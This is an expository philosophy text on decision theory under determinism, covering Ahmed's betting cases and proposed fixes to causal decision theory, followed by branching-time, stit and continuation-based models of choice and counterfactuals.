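Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, uses the same payoffs and a more exact version of P: the state of the universe yesterday at noon, together with the laws of the actual world, necessitates that she takes Bet 2. The agent can't affect yesterday or the laws, so causal decision theory uses the same probability of P for both bets. If that probability is *p*, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility:

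Bet 1: 10p − 1 × (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: 1 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out ahead by 9 whatever *p* is, so causal decision theory ranks it higher. But under determinism, if she takes Bet 1, the past and the laws necessitated that choice, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out beforehand. The outcomes "Bet 1 and P true" and "Bet 2 and P false" can't happen, yet the whole advantage of Bet 1 comes from comparisons that include them. Evidential decision theory ranks Bet 2 higher, because P has a probability of 0 given Bet 1 and 1 given Bet 2.

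The calculation has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But a 99 per cent accurate predictor can be wrong, so a player might really take both boxes and find the million. Suzie has no such chance of winning $10.

One response, which Williamson and Sandgren attribute to Toby Solomon, is that an agent has to set aside the possibility of determinism while she deliberates. Another, from James Joyce, is to deny that Suzie's choice is a genuine decision. But Suzie doesn't know which bet the past has determined her to take, so as far as she knows, either is still open to her. People who believe in determinism are in the same position whenever they choose anything. If her choice is not a genuine decision, we need some reason why theirs are.

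### Betting on the laws

Ahmed published a companion case in 2013. In Williamson and Sandgren's version, a scientist has strong evidence for a system of deterministic laws, L, and has to end a paper by endorsing or denying L. She cares only about being right, so she assigns a value of 1 to being right and 0 to being wrong.

| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

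If she is 99 per cent confident of L, she should obviously endorse it. But on Lewis's ranking, whenever she would be right if she endorsed L, she would also be right if she denied it.

Suppose she in fact endorses L, and L is true. The nearest worlds where she denies it have the same past as ours until a small miracle. Since L and that past together necessitate that she endorses L, L is false in those worlds. So if she had denied L, she would have been right.

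Now suppose she denies L but would have been right if she had endorsed it. Then L is true in the nearest worlds where she endorses it, and those worlds share our past until shortly before the choice. If L were also true in our world, the same past and the same deterministic laws would have led her to endorse it here. She didn't, so L is false in our world, and she is right to deny it.

Either way, "if she denied L, she would be right" is at least as probable as "if she endorsed L, she would be right". So the counterfactual version of causal decision theory permits her to deny L, no matter how much evidence she has for it.

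### Would a different past help?

A causal decision theorist could avoid both results by adopting Dorr's view of counterfactuals. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* that the counterfactual version of the theory then gives the answers Ahmed wants. If Suzie took Bet 1, the past would have been one that made her take it, so P would be false and she would lose $1. If the scientist denied L, the laws would still be as they are, so she would probably be wrong.

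But the same kind of problem arises for Dorr when the bet is about the past. Gallow describes an agent who is certain that determinism is true and that the universe began in a particular state, c:

| | The initial state was c | The initial state was not c |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

She should take bet *a* and collect $10. But on Dorr's view, if she is going to take *a*, then had she taken *b*, the initial state would have been different and *b* would have paid $11. If she is going to take *b*, she will get $1, and *a* would have paid nothing. So *b* looks better by $1 in either case, and causal decision theory ranks it higher. If the columns are about whether a miracle occurs, the same payoffs create this problem for Lewis.

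Kment produces another counterexample by changing P. Ahmed's P concerns the actual laws and whatever state the universe was in yesterday, while Kment's concerns the universe's actual state yesterday and whatever the laws are. The payoffs stay the same. On Dorr's view, the laws would be the same whichever bet the agent took, so the truth of Kment's P doesn't depend on her choice, and Bet 1 is again ahead by $9.

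Gallow's semantics holds the initial state and the laws fixed separately, so causal decision theory correctly favours bet *a* in both of his cases. It's less clear that his semantics helps with Ahmed's own table. If nearby worlds are as Lewis describes them, Suzie's choice has no influence on P either, and the calculation in favour of Bet 1 is unchanged.

Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* gives one diagnosis for all of these cases. Causal decision theorists want to hold fixed everything outside the agent's causal control, including the distant past and the laws. But under determinism the past and the laws together entail what she will do, so holding both fixed leaves her nothing to choose. If the theorist lets either one vary, Ahmed or Kment can offer a bet on it.

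### Giving some outcomes no weight

Williamson and Sandgren want causal decision theory to hold the laws fixed in the scientist's case, and they offer two ways to do so. One is to add impossible worlds to the theory, including worlds with our past and our deterministic laws in which the agent does something they rule out. If such worlds can be nearer than any possible world, the laws would have been the same had she acted differently. Endorsing L then has a value of 0.99, her confidence in L, and denying it has a value of 0.01.

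This proposal needs a ranking of impossible worlds. Without some restriction, a world where every sentence is true might be among the nearest, and every counterfactual could become trivially true. Williamson and Sandgren therefore count a world as further away the more impossibilities it contains. They also have to assign utilities to impossible outcomes. And they accept, as Gallow does, that P and Q can each be true if she acts differently even though "P and Q" is not.

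Their other proposal keeps possible worlds but changes what the scientist is betting on. They suggest that when she endorses L, she claims that *this* world obeys L. If she had chosen differently, other laws would have held, but it would still be true of this world that it obeys L. They deny that betting on whichever world would result from her choice is a genuine decision, since the facts about which option would win could then depend on which one she took.

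Neither proposal helps Suzie. Once the theory holds both the past and the laws fixed, it also holds P fixed and ranks Bet 1 higher, which costs her $1. Williamson and Sandgren acknowledge this, and add that the theory also gives the wrong answer in the scientist's case if a physicist tells the scientist that the truth of L determines that she won't endorse it. Her confidence and the payoffs are unchanged, so causal decision theory still favours endorsing L, although she can now do so only if L is false.

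In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) had already proposed a solution, which they call selective causal decision theory. They introduce Simone, who can bet on a proposition H about the past. If H is true, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false, she loses $10. She is 99 per cent confident of H, so by the usual causal calculation the bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But she also knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. Perhaps she would win the car if she bet, but only in a world with different laws, so treating this as a reason to bet would be wishful thinking.

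In the selective theory, the agent gives no weight to any outcome she knows would violate the laws. For each option, she rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to add up to 1, then calculates expected utility as usual. For Simone, this eliminates the outcome with the car. Betting is then worth −10 and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses.

In Ahmed's table, it eliminates the $10 win from Bet 1 and the $10 loss from Bet 2. Bet 1 then has a value of −1 and Bet 2 a value of 1, so Suzie takes Bet 2 and wins $1. Sandgren and Williamson's version of the table pays $2 for winning Bet 2, but this doesn't change the ranking. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the player doesn't know that any of the four outcomes violates the laws, so all four keep their weight and she takes both boxes.

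The selective theory gives up the rule that an option is better overall if it is better in every state of the world. It also depends on what the agent knows. Sandgren and Williamson assume for simplicity that she is certain which outcomes violate the laws, then consider relaxing that assumption. Relaxing it matters because, as Kment notes, Ahmed's agent is only highly confident of determinism. If the theory eliminated outcomes only when she was certain they violated the laws, an agent with a slight doubt would still take Bet 1 and almost certainly lose.

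In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the selective theory can recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem, as its authors hope. The theory seems to have particular trouble with the version in which the player knows that the laws and the past guarantee a correct prediction. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then be as impossible as Suzie winning $10, so the player should give that outcome no weight. The same goes for taking one box and finding it empty. The only outcomes left to compare are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

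### Options that the facts allow

Kment accepts a result of this kind and builds a theory around it. He argues that a deliberating agent should hold fixed all the facts her decision doesn't affect, which include the laws and, if causation never runs backwards, the whole past. If those facts rule out an option, there is no fact about how well it would turn out given them. So she should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compossible with the unaffected facts, meaning that they can all be true together. She averages only over the situations she considers possible in which this assumption holds.

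On Ahmed's table, she first assumes that the past and the laws allow Bet 1. Under determinism they necessitate it, so P is false and Bet 1 is worth −1. She then assumes that they allow Bet 2, so P is true and Bet 2 is worth 1. She takes Bet 2, as she would under the selective theory.

Kment proves that when the agent is certain that unaffected facts determine whether she takes an option, his theory gives the option the same value as evidential decision theory does. When she is certain that they don't, his theory gives the option the same value as the counterfactual formula does. When she is unsure, the option's value is a weighted average of the two, and the weights depend on how probable it is that unaffected facts determine her action, given that they allow her to take the option.

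So a player who is certain of determinism should take one box, even if the predictor is sometimes wrong. Kment therefore gives up the most popular argument for two-boxing, that it is better whatever the opaque box contains. He says that the verdict for a player who is unsure about determinism depends on the details of her beliefs. With the usual payoffs, quite a small probability is enough. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that determinism is true, that she is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate whether or not determinism is true. The evidential part of Kment's average then has a weight of about 0.005. One-boxing is ahead by $979,000 in that part and behind by $1,000 in the other:

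0.005 × 979,000 − 0.995 × 1,000 = 3,900

One-boxing is better by about $3,900. To keep two-boxing, a causal decision theorist would have to be almost certain that determinism is false, and few people have grounds for that certainty.

Kment's theory can also favour betting against a law that the agent thinks is probably true. In one of his examples, she considers three situations possible:

| Situation | Probability | What the facts allow |
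|---|---|---|
| L is true and, with the past, necessitates denying L | 0.6 | Only denying |
| L is true and, with the past, necessitates endorsing L | 0.1 | Only endorsing |
| L is false and the laws are indeterministic | 0.3 | Either |

She is 70 per cent confident of L. To evaluate endorsing L, she ignores the situation where the facts rule out endorsing it. That leaves a probability of 0.4, of which 0.1 belongs to a situation where L is true, so endorsing has a value of 1/4. To evaluate denying L, she ignores the situation where the facts rule out denying it. That leaves 0.9, of which 0.3 belongs to a situation where L is false, so denying has a value of 1/3. On Kment's theory she should therefore deny L, which he finds plausible on reflection. But she knows that L is more likely to be true than false, and in the example her choosing to endorse it would be no evidence against it, so evidential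 decision theory would tell her to endorse it. Many readers will count this verdict against Kment's theory.

The trade-offs in these proposals may be unavoidable. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga considers all theories that evaluate an option by supposing that the agent takes it and averaging over what would then be the case. He argues that no such theory can recommend both endorsing well-supported deterministic laws and taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on those laws. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara tries to save causal decision theory by letting the relevant counterfactuals vary with context, and claims to get both of Ahmed's cases right.

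### Questions the choice didn't raise

Ahmed concludes that an agent chooses between complete worlds, which differ in their pasts as well as their futures, rather than between futures that branch from a shared past. Suzie has some reason to see her decision this way, because her winnings depend on what the past was like.

The person at the fridge only needs to know about the drinks. Lewis thinks that if the person had taken the beer, a small miracle would have happened just before. Dorr thinks that some atoms would have been in slightly different places since the beginning of the universe. Lewis and Dorr can agree completely about whether the beer would be cold and how much the person would enjoy it, so they give the beer the same value. They disagree because a possible world settles every matter of fact at every time, so anyone who evaluates the choice by comparing such worlds has to say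 whether the laws or the remote past would have been different.

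## Local alternatives in branching time

In branching time, taking either drink first is a possible continuation of exactly the same past, so the question of whether the past or the laws would have been different doesn't arise. Saul Kripke suggested the idea in a letter to the logician Arthur Prior in 1958, and Prior developed it in the 1960s. Prior believed that the future is open, meaning that from some points onwards more than one course of events really is possible. He also complained that philosophers who say that something could have happened seldom ask when. For example, the person at the fridge can still take the beer first at noon, but not a minute later, when they already have the milk in their hand.

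In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), a tree is a set of moments with an "earlier than" relation that meets four conditions:

- No moment is earlier than itself.
- If m is earlier than m′ and m′ is earlier than m″, then m is earlier than m″.
- If m and m′ are both earlier than m″, then they are the same moment or one is earlier than the other, so the tree never branches towards the past.
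- For any two moments, some moment is earlier than or identical to each of them, so all branches share a trunk.

A moment is the state of the entire universe at an instant. A history is a complete path through the tree. It is a set of moments in which one of any two is earlier than the other, and adding any other moment would break this rule.

A very small tree is enough for the fridge. At moment m₀ the fridge is open and both drinks are inside. On one branch the person takes the beer. On the other they take the milk, and at m₁ they are holding it. The tree branches again there, because they may drink the milk or put it back. If we ignore everything else that could vary, there are three histories:

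| History | What happens | Passes through |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | They take the milk and drink it | m₀ and m₁ |
| h₂ | They take the milk and put it back | m₀ and m₁ |
| h₃ | They take the beer | m₀ only |

At m₀, "they will drink the milk" is true relative to h₁ and false relative to h₂ and h₃, so branching-time theorists usually evaluate a sentence relative to both a moment and a history. A sentence is settled at a moment if it is true there relative to every history through that moment. At m₁ it is settled that they took the milk, but not that they will drink it.

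The branches represent what can really happen from m₀ onwards, regardless of what anyone knows. If the person has forgotten whether they bought the milk on Monday or Tuesday, both pasts are possible as far as they know, but the tree contains only one of them.

### Choices as groups of histories

Stit theory, the logic of "seeing to it that", adds agents to the tree. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) describes models in which each agent has a partition of the histories through each moment. The partition divides these histories into non-empty cells, with each history in exactly one cell, and each cell is one of the agent's possible choices. At m₀ the person's choices are {h₁, h₂}, taking the milk, and {h₃}, taking the beer.

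The person can't choose between h₁ and h₂ at m₀, because the two histories are undivided there. Two histories are undivided at a moment if they also share a later one, as h₁ and h₂ share m₁. Stit theorists usually require undivided histories to belong to the same cell, a condition known as no choice between undivided histories. The person may already intend at m₀ to drink the milk, but they could still put it back at m₁. Their partition first separates {h₁} from {h₂} at m₁.

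Balbiani and colleagues write [i]φ for "agent i sees to it that φ". This formula is true at moment m and history h if φ is true at m relative to every history in the cell that contains h. At m₀ on h₁, the person sees to it that the milk will leave the fridge, because it does on both h₁ and h₂. They don't yet see to it that they will drink it, even though on h₁ they will. On this definition, everyone also sees to it that two plus two is four. The "deliberative" version of the operator avoids this by also requiring φ to be false on some history through m, so that things could have gone otherwise.

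Stit models also obey independence of agents. If we pick one cell for each agent at a moment, at least one history must belong to all of them. Suppose a flatmate decides at m₀ whether to run a bath. The small tree cannot represent this decision. Since h₁ and h₂ must be in the same cell, the flatmate's two cells could only be {h₁, h₂} and {h₃}. But the flatmate's {h₃} shares no history with the person's {h₁, h₂}, so that combination of choices would be impossible. If both have a real choice at m₀, at least four branches must start there, one for each combination of drink and bath.

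Independence implies that no agent can fix what another agent is choosing at the same moment. Balbiani and colleagues derive that agent 1 can see to it that agent 0 sees to it that φ only when φ is settled anyway. For example, the cell for taking the milk overlaps every cell the flatmate has. So if taking the milk ensured that the flatmate guarantees φ, all the flatmate's choices would guarantee φ, and φ would be true on every history.

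### Why a history is not local

Stit theory begins with a choice at a particular moment, but it treats each possible choice as a set of histories, and a history covers all of space and time. In a realistic tree, the set for taking the milk would contain a separate history for every way the weather in Lima might go next March.

In *Branching with a Humean face*, Wroński (2023) argues that histories should be called "possible worlds", because branching theorists count "possibly P" as true when P is true on some history. Nuel Belnap, who founded the theory of branching space-times, and his followers prefer to call the whole tree one world with many possible histories. The choice of name hardly matters for the theory of choice, since a history settles every matter of fact under either name. But histories share their early parts with other histories, whereas Lewis's worlds have no parts in common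 and can at most match.

Müller (2013), in *Alternatives to histories*, identifies three roles that histories play in branching theories. They appear in the axioms, sentences about the future are true or false relative to them, and they determine which events are consistent. Events are consistent, meaning they can all happen together, if and only if a single history contains them all. Anyone who wants to do without histories needs a replacement for each role.

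Moments aren't local either, because when the tree branches at m₀, the whole universe branches, including parts that have nothing to do with the fridge. Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu acknowledged that this idea of a moment is Newtonian, because it assumes "entire instantaneous world-slices". Relativity has no single way of slicing the universe into instants.

In 1992 Belnap replaced moments with point events, which are idealised events at one place and one time. In this theory, e < e′ means that e′ lies in a possible future of e. Two events far apart may be unordered even though they can both happen, so a history is no longer a single line. *New Foundations for Branching Space-Times* (Belnap, Müller and Placek 2021) instead defines a history as a maximal directed set. A set is directed if, for any two events in it, it also contains an event such that each of the two is either in its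 past or identical to it. The reasoning is that two events must be compatible if both lie in the past of some possible event. For example, somebody could later look back on rain next week in both Pittsburgh and Kraków, but not on a single coin toss that came up both heads and tails.

If events are points, what is open at the fridge needn't make any difference in Kraków. But histories are still as large as before, and Placek points out that defining them in this way causes trouble in general relativity. Even simple spacetimes, such as Schwarzschild's, contain pairs of events that are not both in the past of any event. The definition would put such events in different histories, although they belong to a single spacetime that doesn't branch.

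### Continuations

Placek keeps the point events and their order, but he defines the alternatives open at an event by how later events are connected to one another. His basic tool is the snake-link, a finite sequence of events e₁, …, eₙ in which neighbours are always comparable:

eᵢ ≤ eᵢ₊₁ or eᵢ₊₁ ≤ eᵢ, for every i from 1 to n − 1

A snake-link is above e if all its events are strictly later than e. Two events x and y belong to the same continuation of e, written x ≈ₑ y, if a snake-link above e runs from x to y.

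Let e be the opening of the fridge. Drinking the milk and putting it back both come after holding it, so the sequence of drinking, holding and putting back is a snake-link, and all of it is later than e. Drinking the milk and putting it back therefore belong to the same continuation of e, although they can't both happen. Holding the milk and holding the beer belong to different continuations, because any snake-link between them would have to include e or something earlier, and so would not be entirely later than e.

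Each event later than e is linked to itself by a sequence with one member, a link from x to y also works in reverse, and a link from x to y followed by one from y to z gives a link from x to z. So ≈ₑ is an equivalence relation, and it divides everything later than e into groups that don't overlap. Placek calls this partition Πₑ. The members of Πₑ are the continuations of e, and e is a choice event if it has more than one. Opening the fridge has two, corresponding to {h₁, h₂} and {h₃}, although the definition doesn't mention histories. Holding the milk is also a choice event. One of its two continuations includes drinking the milk, and the other includes putting it back.

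Placek needs links that can zigzag because, for two events in the same continuation, there may be no event after e that precedes both. Suppose a lamp flashes at e, sending one ray of light left and another right, with event x on the left ray and event y on the right. Since nothing outruns light, any event after e that precedes x must be on the left ray, and any that precedes y must be on the right ray. So no event after e precedes both. But signals from x and y can meet at a later event z, and then x, z, y is a snake-link above e.

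The definition also depends on there being a last shared event wherever courses of events diverge. If two courses are the same at every time before noon and different from noon onwards, every shared event is followed by another shared event, which links the later events on both courses into a single continuation. No event then has more than one continuation, so there is no choice event even though the courses diverge. Placek rules this out with an axiom that if any events precede both x and y, at least one of those earlier events is maximal, meaning that no event after it precedes both.

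That axiom may not describe anything deep about the world. Belnap and colleagues develop a version of branching space-times in which diverging histories each have a first event of their own and share no last event. The first events of the alternatives form a "choice set". They prove that structures of either kind can be translated into the other, and conclude that choosing between them is a matter of convenience. The version with choice sets suits physics better because ordinary spacetime coordinates don't work around a last shared event.

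A continuation is local because it begins at one event and leaves open which of the possible later events will happen, but it can still be large. The one that begins with taking the milk contains every event that could ever follow, including events centuries later that exclude one another. Placek also defines smaller objects called l-events, which are non-empty sets of point events that can happen together. An l-event can have gaps, so it might include taking the milk at noon and drinking it at five past, with nothing specified in between. A person can reasonably predict something like that.

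### Transitions

Antje Rumberg's transition semantics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transition Semantics* sets out, builds up a course of events from individual steps. A transition is a pair consisting of a branching moment and one group of histories that are undivided there. The fridge tree has four:

| Transition | Starts at | Histories it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Take the milk | m₀ | h₁, h₂ |
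| Take the beer | m₀ | h₃ |
| Drink the milk | m₁ | h₁ |
| Put the milk back | m₁ | h₂ |

One transition precedes another if it starts earlier and allows all the histories the other allows and more. A possible course of events is a chain of transitions that includes every transition that precedes any of its members. So {take the milk} is one, and {take the milk, drink the milk} is another, but {drink the milk} isn't, because the person has to take the milk first. The empty set is also a possible course of events, and it allows all three histories. A course of events can be incomplete and grow as the person makes further choices.

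In Rumberg's semantics, something will happen relative to a course of events if it happens on every history the course still allows. Relative to {take the milk}, the sentence "the person will drink the milk" is false at m₀, since h₂ is still allowed. The sentence becomes true if the transition for drinking is added. Her language includes a stability operator for such cases. A sentence is stably true if it is true relative to the present course of events and all its extensions, and stably false if it is false relative to all of them. Relative to {take the milk}, "the person will hold the milk" is stably true, while "the person will drink the milk" is neither stably true nor stably false.

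Placek evaluates sentences at an event and an l-event. A sentence is definitely true if it holds on every extension of the l-event that reaches far enough into the future, definitely false if its negation does, and indefinite otherwise. At the opening of the fridge, given only that the person will hold the milk, it is indefinite whether they will drink it. Rumberg's "false, but not stably" and Placek's "indefinite" describe the same open possibility, so the two accounts seem to differ here only in how they label it.

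Both theories distinguish what will happen from what has to happen. Relative to {take the milk}, it is true at m₀ that the person will take the milk, but it isn't settled, because {take the beer} is also possible from m₀. An agent who is going to take the milk needs this distinction to treat the beer as an option.

Rumberg's theory includes two older accounts of the future as special cases. If the model's only course of events is the empty set, "it will happen" means that it happens on every history through the moment, which is the Peircean view. If the model contains only complete chains, the result is the Ockhamist view, on which a statement about the future is true or false relative to a whole history. The theory adds the cases between these two, where some choices have narrowed down the histories and others haven't.

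But Rumberg's account still uses histories, since each transition contains a set of them. One remedy is Placek's definition of a transition as an event paired with one of its continuations. Another comes from Rumberg and Alberto Zanardo, who showed that each set of transitions corresponds to exactly one "pruning", the tree without the branches that the set excludes. Cutting off the beer branch gives the same information as {take the milk}. But on Rumberg's definition, checking whether something *will* happen still requires considering all the histories that remain.

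### Two distant coins

Müller argues that consistency has both local and global aspects, and asks how far a local notion of consistency can replace histories. He builds a new semantics for branching time by combining two earlier attempts to replace them. In the fridge example, a local notion seems to be enough. Drinking the milk excludes putting it back because the two acts lie in different continuations of one event, and we can see this without checking the rest of the universe.

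It is harder to say what makes two distant events jointly possible. Suppose two people toss coins, Left and Right, so far apart that no signal could pass between the tosses. Each coin can land heads or tails. In an account that uses histories, two heads are jointly possible if some history contains both outcomes.

Placek first considers a simple definition without histories, on which two events are consistent if one precedes the other, or if they are unordered and don't lie in different continuations of any choice event. He shows that this fails when the outcomes are correlated. If the coins always land opposite ways, Left heads and Right heads are inconsistent, since no event follows both. But Left heads comes after only the Left toss, and Right heads comes after only the Right toss. Neither toss has both of them in its future, so they can't lie in different continuations of either one,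 and they are wrongly classed as consistent on the simple definition.

Such correlations matter because they arise in quantum mechanics, where measurements on distant entangled particles can have outcomes that never occur together. Branching theorists call this "funny business". Müller, Belnap and Kishida's *Funny business in branching space-times* distinguishes two forms. In the combinatorial form, a combination that looks consistent doesn't exist. In the explanatory form, an inconsistency has no localised explanation.

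Placek's amended definition restricts which snake-links count. For any event e, let Wₑ be the set of events later than every choice event in e's past. Then e and e′ are consistent if a snake-link joins them and each of its events belongs to Wₑ or to Wₑ′. If the two coin tosses are the only choice events, every event in a link from Left heads to Right heads must be later than at least one of the tosses.

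If the coins are uncorrelated, there can be an event z at which somebody reads both results and finds two heads. The sequence Left heads, z, Right heads is then a permitted link, so Left heads and Right heads are consistent.

If the coins always land opposite ways, no permitted link connects Left heads to Right heads. A link that starts from Left heads stays in the continuation where Left lands heads as long as it stays later than the Left toss. To reach Right heads, it must step from an event later than the Left toss to an event later than the Right toss. These neighbours are comparable, so one of them is later than both tosses. That event lies in the heads continuation of Left, and therefore in the tails continuation of Right. From there, the link can stay among events where Right lands tails or cross back to events where Left lands heads, but it never reaches Right heads.

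However, the amended definition doesn't handle every correlation. Suppose the only impossible combination is two heads. A link can now take a longer route:

1. It goes up from Left heads to an event that follows Left heads and Right tails, then down to Right tails.
2. It goes up from Right tails to an event that follows two tails, then down to Left tails.
3. It goes up from Left tails to an event that follows Left tails and Right heads, then down to Right heads.

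Every event on this route comes after at least one of the tosses, so the two heads outcomes are consistent under Placek's definition, even though no event could follow both.

| Possible combinations | Two heads, simple definition | Two heads, amended definition | Can any event follow two heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Consistent | Consistent | Yes |
| Only opposite results | Consistent | Inconsistent | No |
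| All except two heads | Consistent | Consistent | No |

One could require any two consistent events to have an event after both of them. This gives the right answer in all three rows, but the condition fails in Schwarzschild's spacetime, which Placek wanted his theory to accommodate.

A similar problem arises for sets of more than two events, because Placek calls a set consistent if every two of its members are. Suppose three distant coins always show an even number of heads between them. Any two can land heads if the third lands tails, so three heads are consistent in pairs, even though they can never all happen. No history in Belnap's sense contains all three, because an event that follows two of the heads would need a later event in common with the third, and there is none. Müller's global aspect of consistency seems not to be reducible here to comparing events two at a time.

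### Do histories come back anyway?

Placek acknowledges that his models still contain histories, which he wants to avoid. By the Zorn–Kuratowski lemma, a standard result of set theory, every chain of events in a model can be extended to a maximal chain, and every directed set to a maximal directed set. Histories are defined as maximal chains in branching time and as maximal directed sets in branching space-times.

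Placek replies that the existence of such a set doesn't oblige anyone to treat it as a possible course of events. Models of branching space-times also contain maximal chains, but a maximal chain there is usually just one path through spacetime, and nobody takes it to represent a complete possibility. He recommends treating maximal directed sets the same way. In his theory, continuations and l-events represent what is possible, and the maximal sets have no ontological significance.

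This is a reasonable reply about what exists, and it also has a practical use. Suppose the person opens the fridge every morning and can always take either drink. They could then take the milk every day for any finite number of days. It doesn't automatically follow that they could take it every day *forever*, but they could if every maximal path is a possible course of events. Some logicians leave the question open by using bundled trees, in which only selected histories count as possible, although every moment must lie on at least one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Richmond Thomason, and later Belnap, Perloff and Xu, objected that this leads to contradictory claims about some indeterministic situations. Placek doesn't have to select any histories, because he treats an endless sequence of mornings as a single possibility only if he has reason to.

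When Placek tests his theory on ordinary sentences about the future, though, he uses branching-time models with instants. Their maximal chains overlap and cross the instants just as histories do. In these models, Placek and a defender of histories differ in which parts of the same structure they use to evaluate sentences.

### Who decides which combinations are possible?

Wroński raises a different difficulty for combining branching with Lewis's Humean view. On that view, everything about a world depends on which local qualities occur at which points of space and time. Some models of branching space-times look well suited to this, because each history is a spacetime with qualities assigned to its points. Wroński asks how many possible worlds there are if we consider only the Left and Right coins.

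Lewis can answer that there are four kinds. His principle of recombination is, roughly, that anything can coexist with anything else in a different place, so each result for Left can occur with each result for Right. A branching model may have two, three or four histories. The researcher decides the number by choosing which complete scenarios to include, so the model can't explain why a combination is missing.

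When physics seems to forbid some combination, a Lewisian can also say that it is possible in the widest sense but violates the laws of nature, which for Lewis summarise the qualities in a world. In their 2022 book on branching space-times, Belnap, Müller and Placek treat what is really possible in a concrete situation as more basic than any law. Wroński infers that they can't use laws to settle which events are jointly possible, and suggests that laws might enter the theory through the rules for assigning qualities to points.

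Some results in branching theory depend on the assumption that every combination of distant outcomes is possible, which Wroński calls modal saturation. One example is the link between Belnap's theory of causation and J. L. Mackie's earlier one. But branching theorists also use the theory to represent quantum correlations as missing combinations of outcomes, which they could not do if they assumed modal saturation in general.

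They could also reject Wroński's Humean starting point, and most of them probably would. If it is a basic fact that each coin can land either way, which results can occur together might also be a basic fact. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help someone reasoning about the coins decide whether to consider three combinations or four.

Replacing histories with continuations doesn't help with this. On Placek's definition, whether two heads are consistent depends on which later events are in the model, and the modeler chooses those too. Stit theorists do have a general answer for simultaneous choices. They assume independence of agents, which guarantees that either drink can go with either decision about the bath. That assumption is doubtful when one agent is a copy of another.

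## What would have happened on another branch

A branching tree shows what could happen after each of an agent's options, but an agent choosing between them usually wants to know what would happen. If the person at the fridge took the milk, they could drink it or put it back. The tree has a branch for each but doesn't show which one they would follow. In *Choice-Driven Counterfactuals*, Canavotto and Pacuit (2022) add this information to stit theory. They study counterfactuals whose truth depends on how we expect agents to act, and their main example is a betting game.

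David nominates either Max or Maxine, then bets on heads or tails. The person he nominated flips a coin, and David wins if it matches his bet. He doesn't know that Max and Maxine each have two trick coins, one with heads on both sides and one with tails on both sides. Max can see his coins and always flips the one that beats David. Maxine can't see hers and picks one at random. The tree has eight histories:

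| History | David nominates | David bets | Coin | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | Max | Heads | Two-headed | Wins |
| g₂ | Max | Heads | Two-tailed | Loses |
| g₃ | Max | Tails | Two-headed | Loses |
| g₄ | Max | Tails | Two-tailed | Wins |
| g₅ | Maxine | Heads | Two-headed | Wins |
| g₆ | Maxine | Heads | Two-tailed | Loses |
| g₇ | Maxine | Tails | Two-headed | Loses |
| g₈ | Maxine | Tails | Two-tailed | Wins |

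Suppose David nominated Max, bet heads and lost, so that g₂ is the actual history. "If David had bet tails, he would still have lost" seems true, because Max would have flipped the other coin. But the tree also contains g₄, where David bets tails against Max and wins. Max could flip the two-tailed coin after a bet on tails, although he wouldn't, and a basic stit model can't represent that difference.

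### What the model needs

In a basic stit model, betting tails after nominating Max is the set of histories {g₃, g₄}, and betting tails after nominating Maxine is {g₇, g₈}, but the model doesn't record that both are bets on tails. Canavotto and Pacuit therefore label every action with a type, so that the if-clause "David had bet tails" picks out all four histories.

They also need to identify moments that occur at the same time on different branches. The sentence is about the bet David has just made, so a bet he made two weeks ago or will make in four days is irrelevant. In their models, time moves in steps, and all moments the same number of steps from the start of the tree form an instant. To evaluate a counterfactual, we look at what is true on other histories at the instant when the speaker utters it.

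*Counterfactuals in Branching Time* (Khaitovich 2021) uses a debating tournament to show why we sometimes have to consider histories that are no longer open. Aristotle beats Berkeley in the first round and then faces Chrysippus. A spectator says that Chrysippus would easily win if he were debating Berkeley. No history still open at that point contains such a debate, so the sentence would be trivially true if we considered only open histories. To avoid this, we have to consider a branch where Berkeley won the first round.

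Khaitovich, however, drops the requirement that the moments always be simultaneous and accepts a weaker logic. When an 18-year-old says "if I were 17, I wouldn't be able to buy wine", the natural comparison is with their own past, not with a branch where they are only 17 today. Dropping the requirement hardly affects choice-relative counterfactuals, since an agent compares options that are all available at the same time.

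The last addition is a list of default actions. An agent's default action at a moment is the one we expect it to take under its usual rule of choice, and any other available action is deviant. The rule may come from habit, preference or social convention, or from a program if the agent is artificial, and it needn't be rational. Unlike a law of nature, the rule can be broken. Someone who normally cheats at cards can play fairly, whereas someone whose legs are hit by a 100-kilogram rolling ball can't avoid falling.

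Max acts deviantly on g₁ and g₄, where he flips the coin that lets David win. Maxine has no rule, so nothing she does is deviant. For simplicity, Canavotto and Pacuit assume that a rule that excludes some of an agent's actions excludes all but one.

### Rewinding to the bet

Canavotto and Pacuit evaluate counterfactuals as Stalnaker and Lewis do, but they rank histories instead of worlds. They first try ranking histories by how few deviant actions they contain, so choice rules have the role that laws of nature have for Lewis. This ranking wrongly makes "he would still have lost" false. David bets tails on g₃, g₄, g₇ and g₈, and three of these histories contain no deviant actions. He wins on one of the three, g₈, but on that history he also nominated Maxine, which is a larger change than the sentence calls for.

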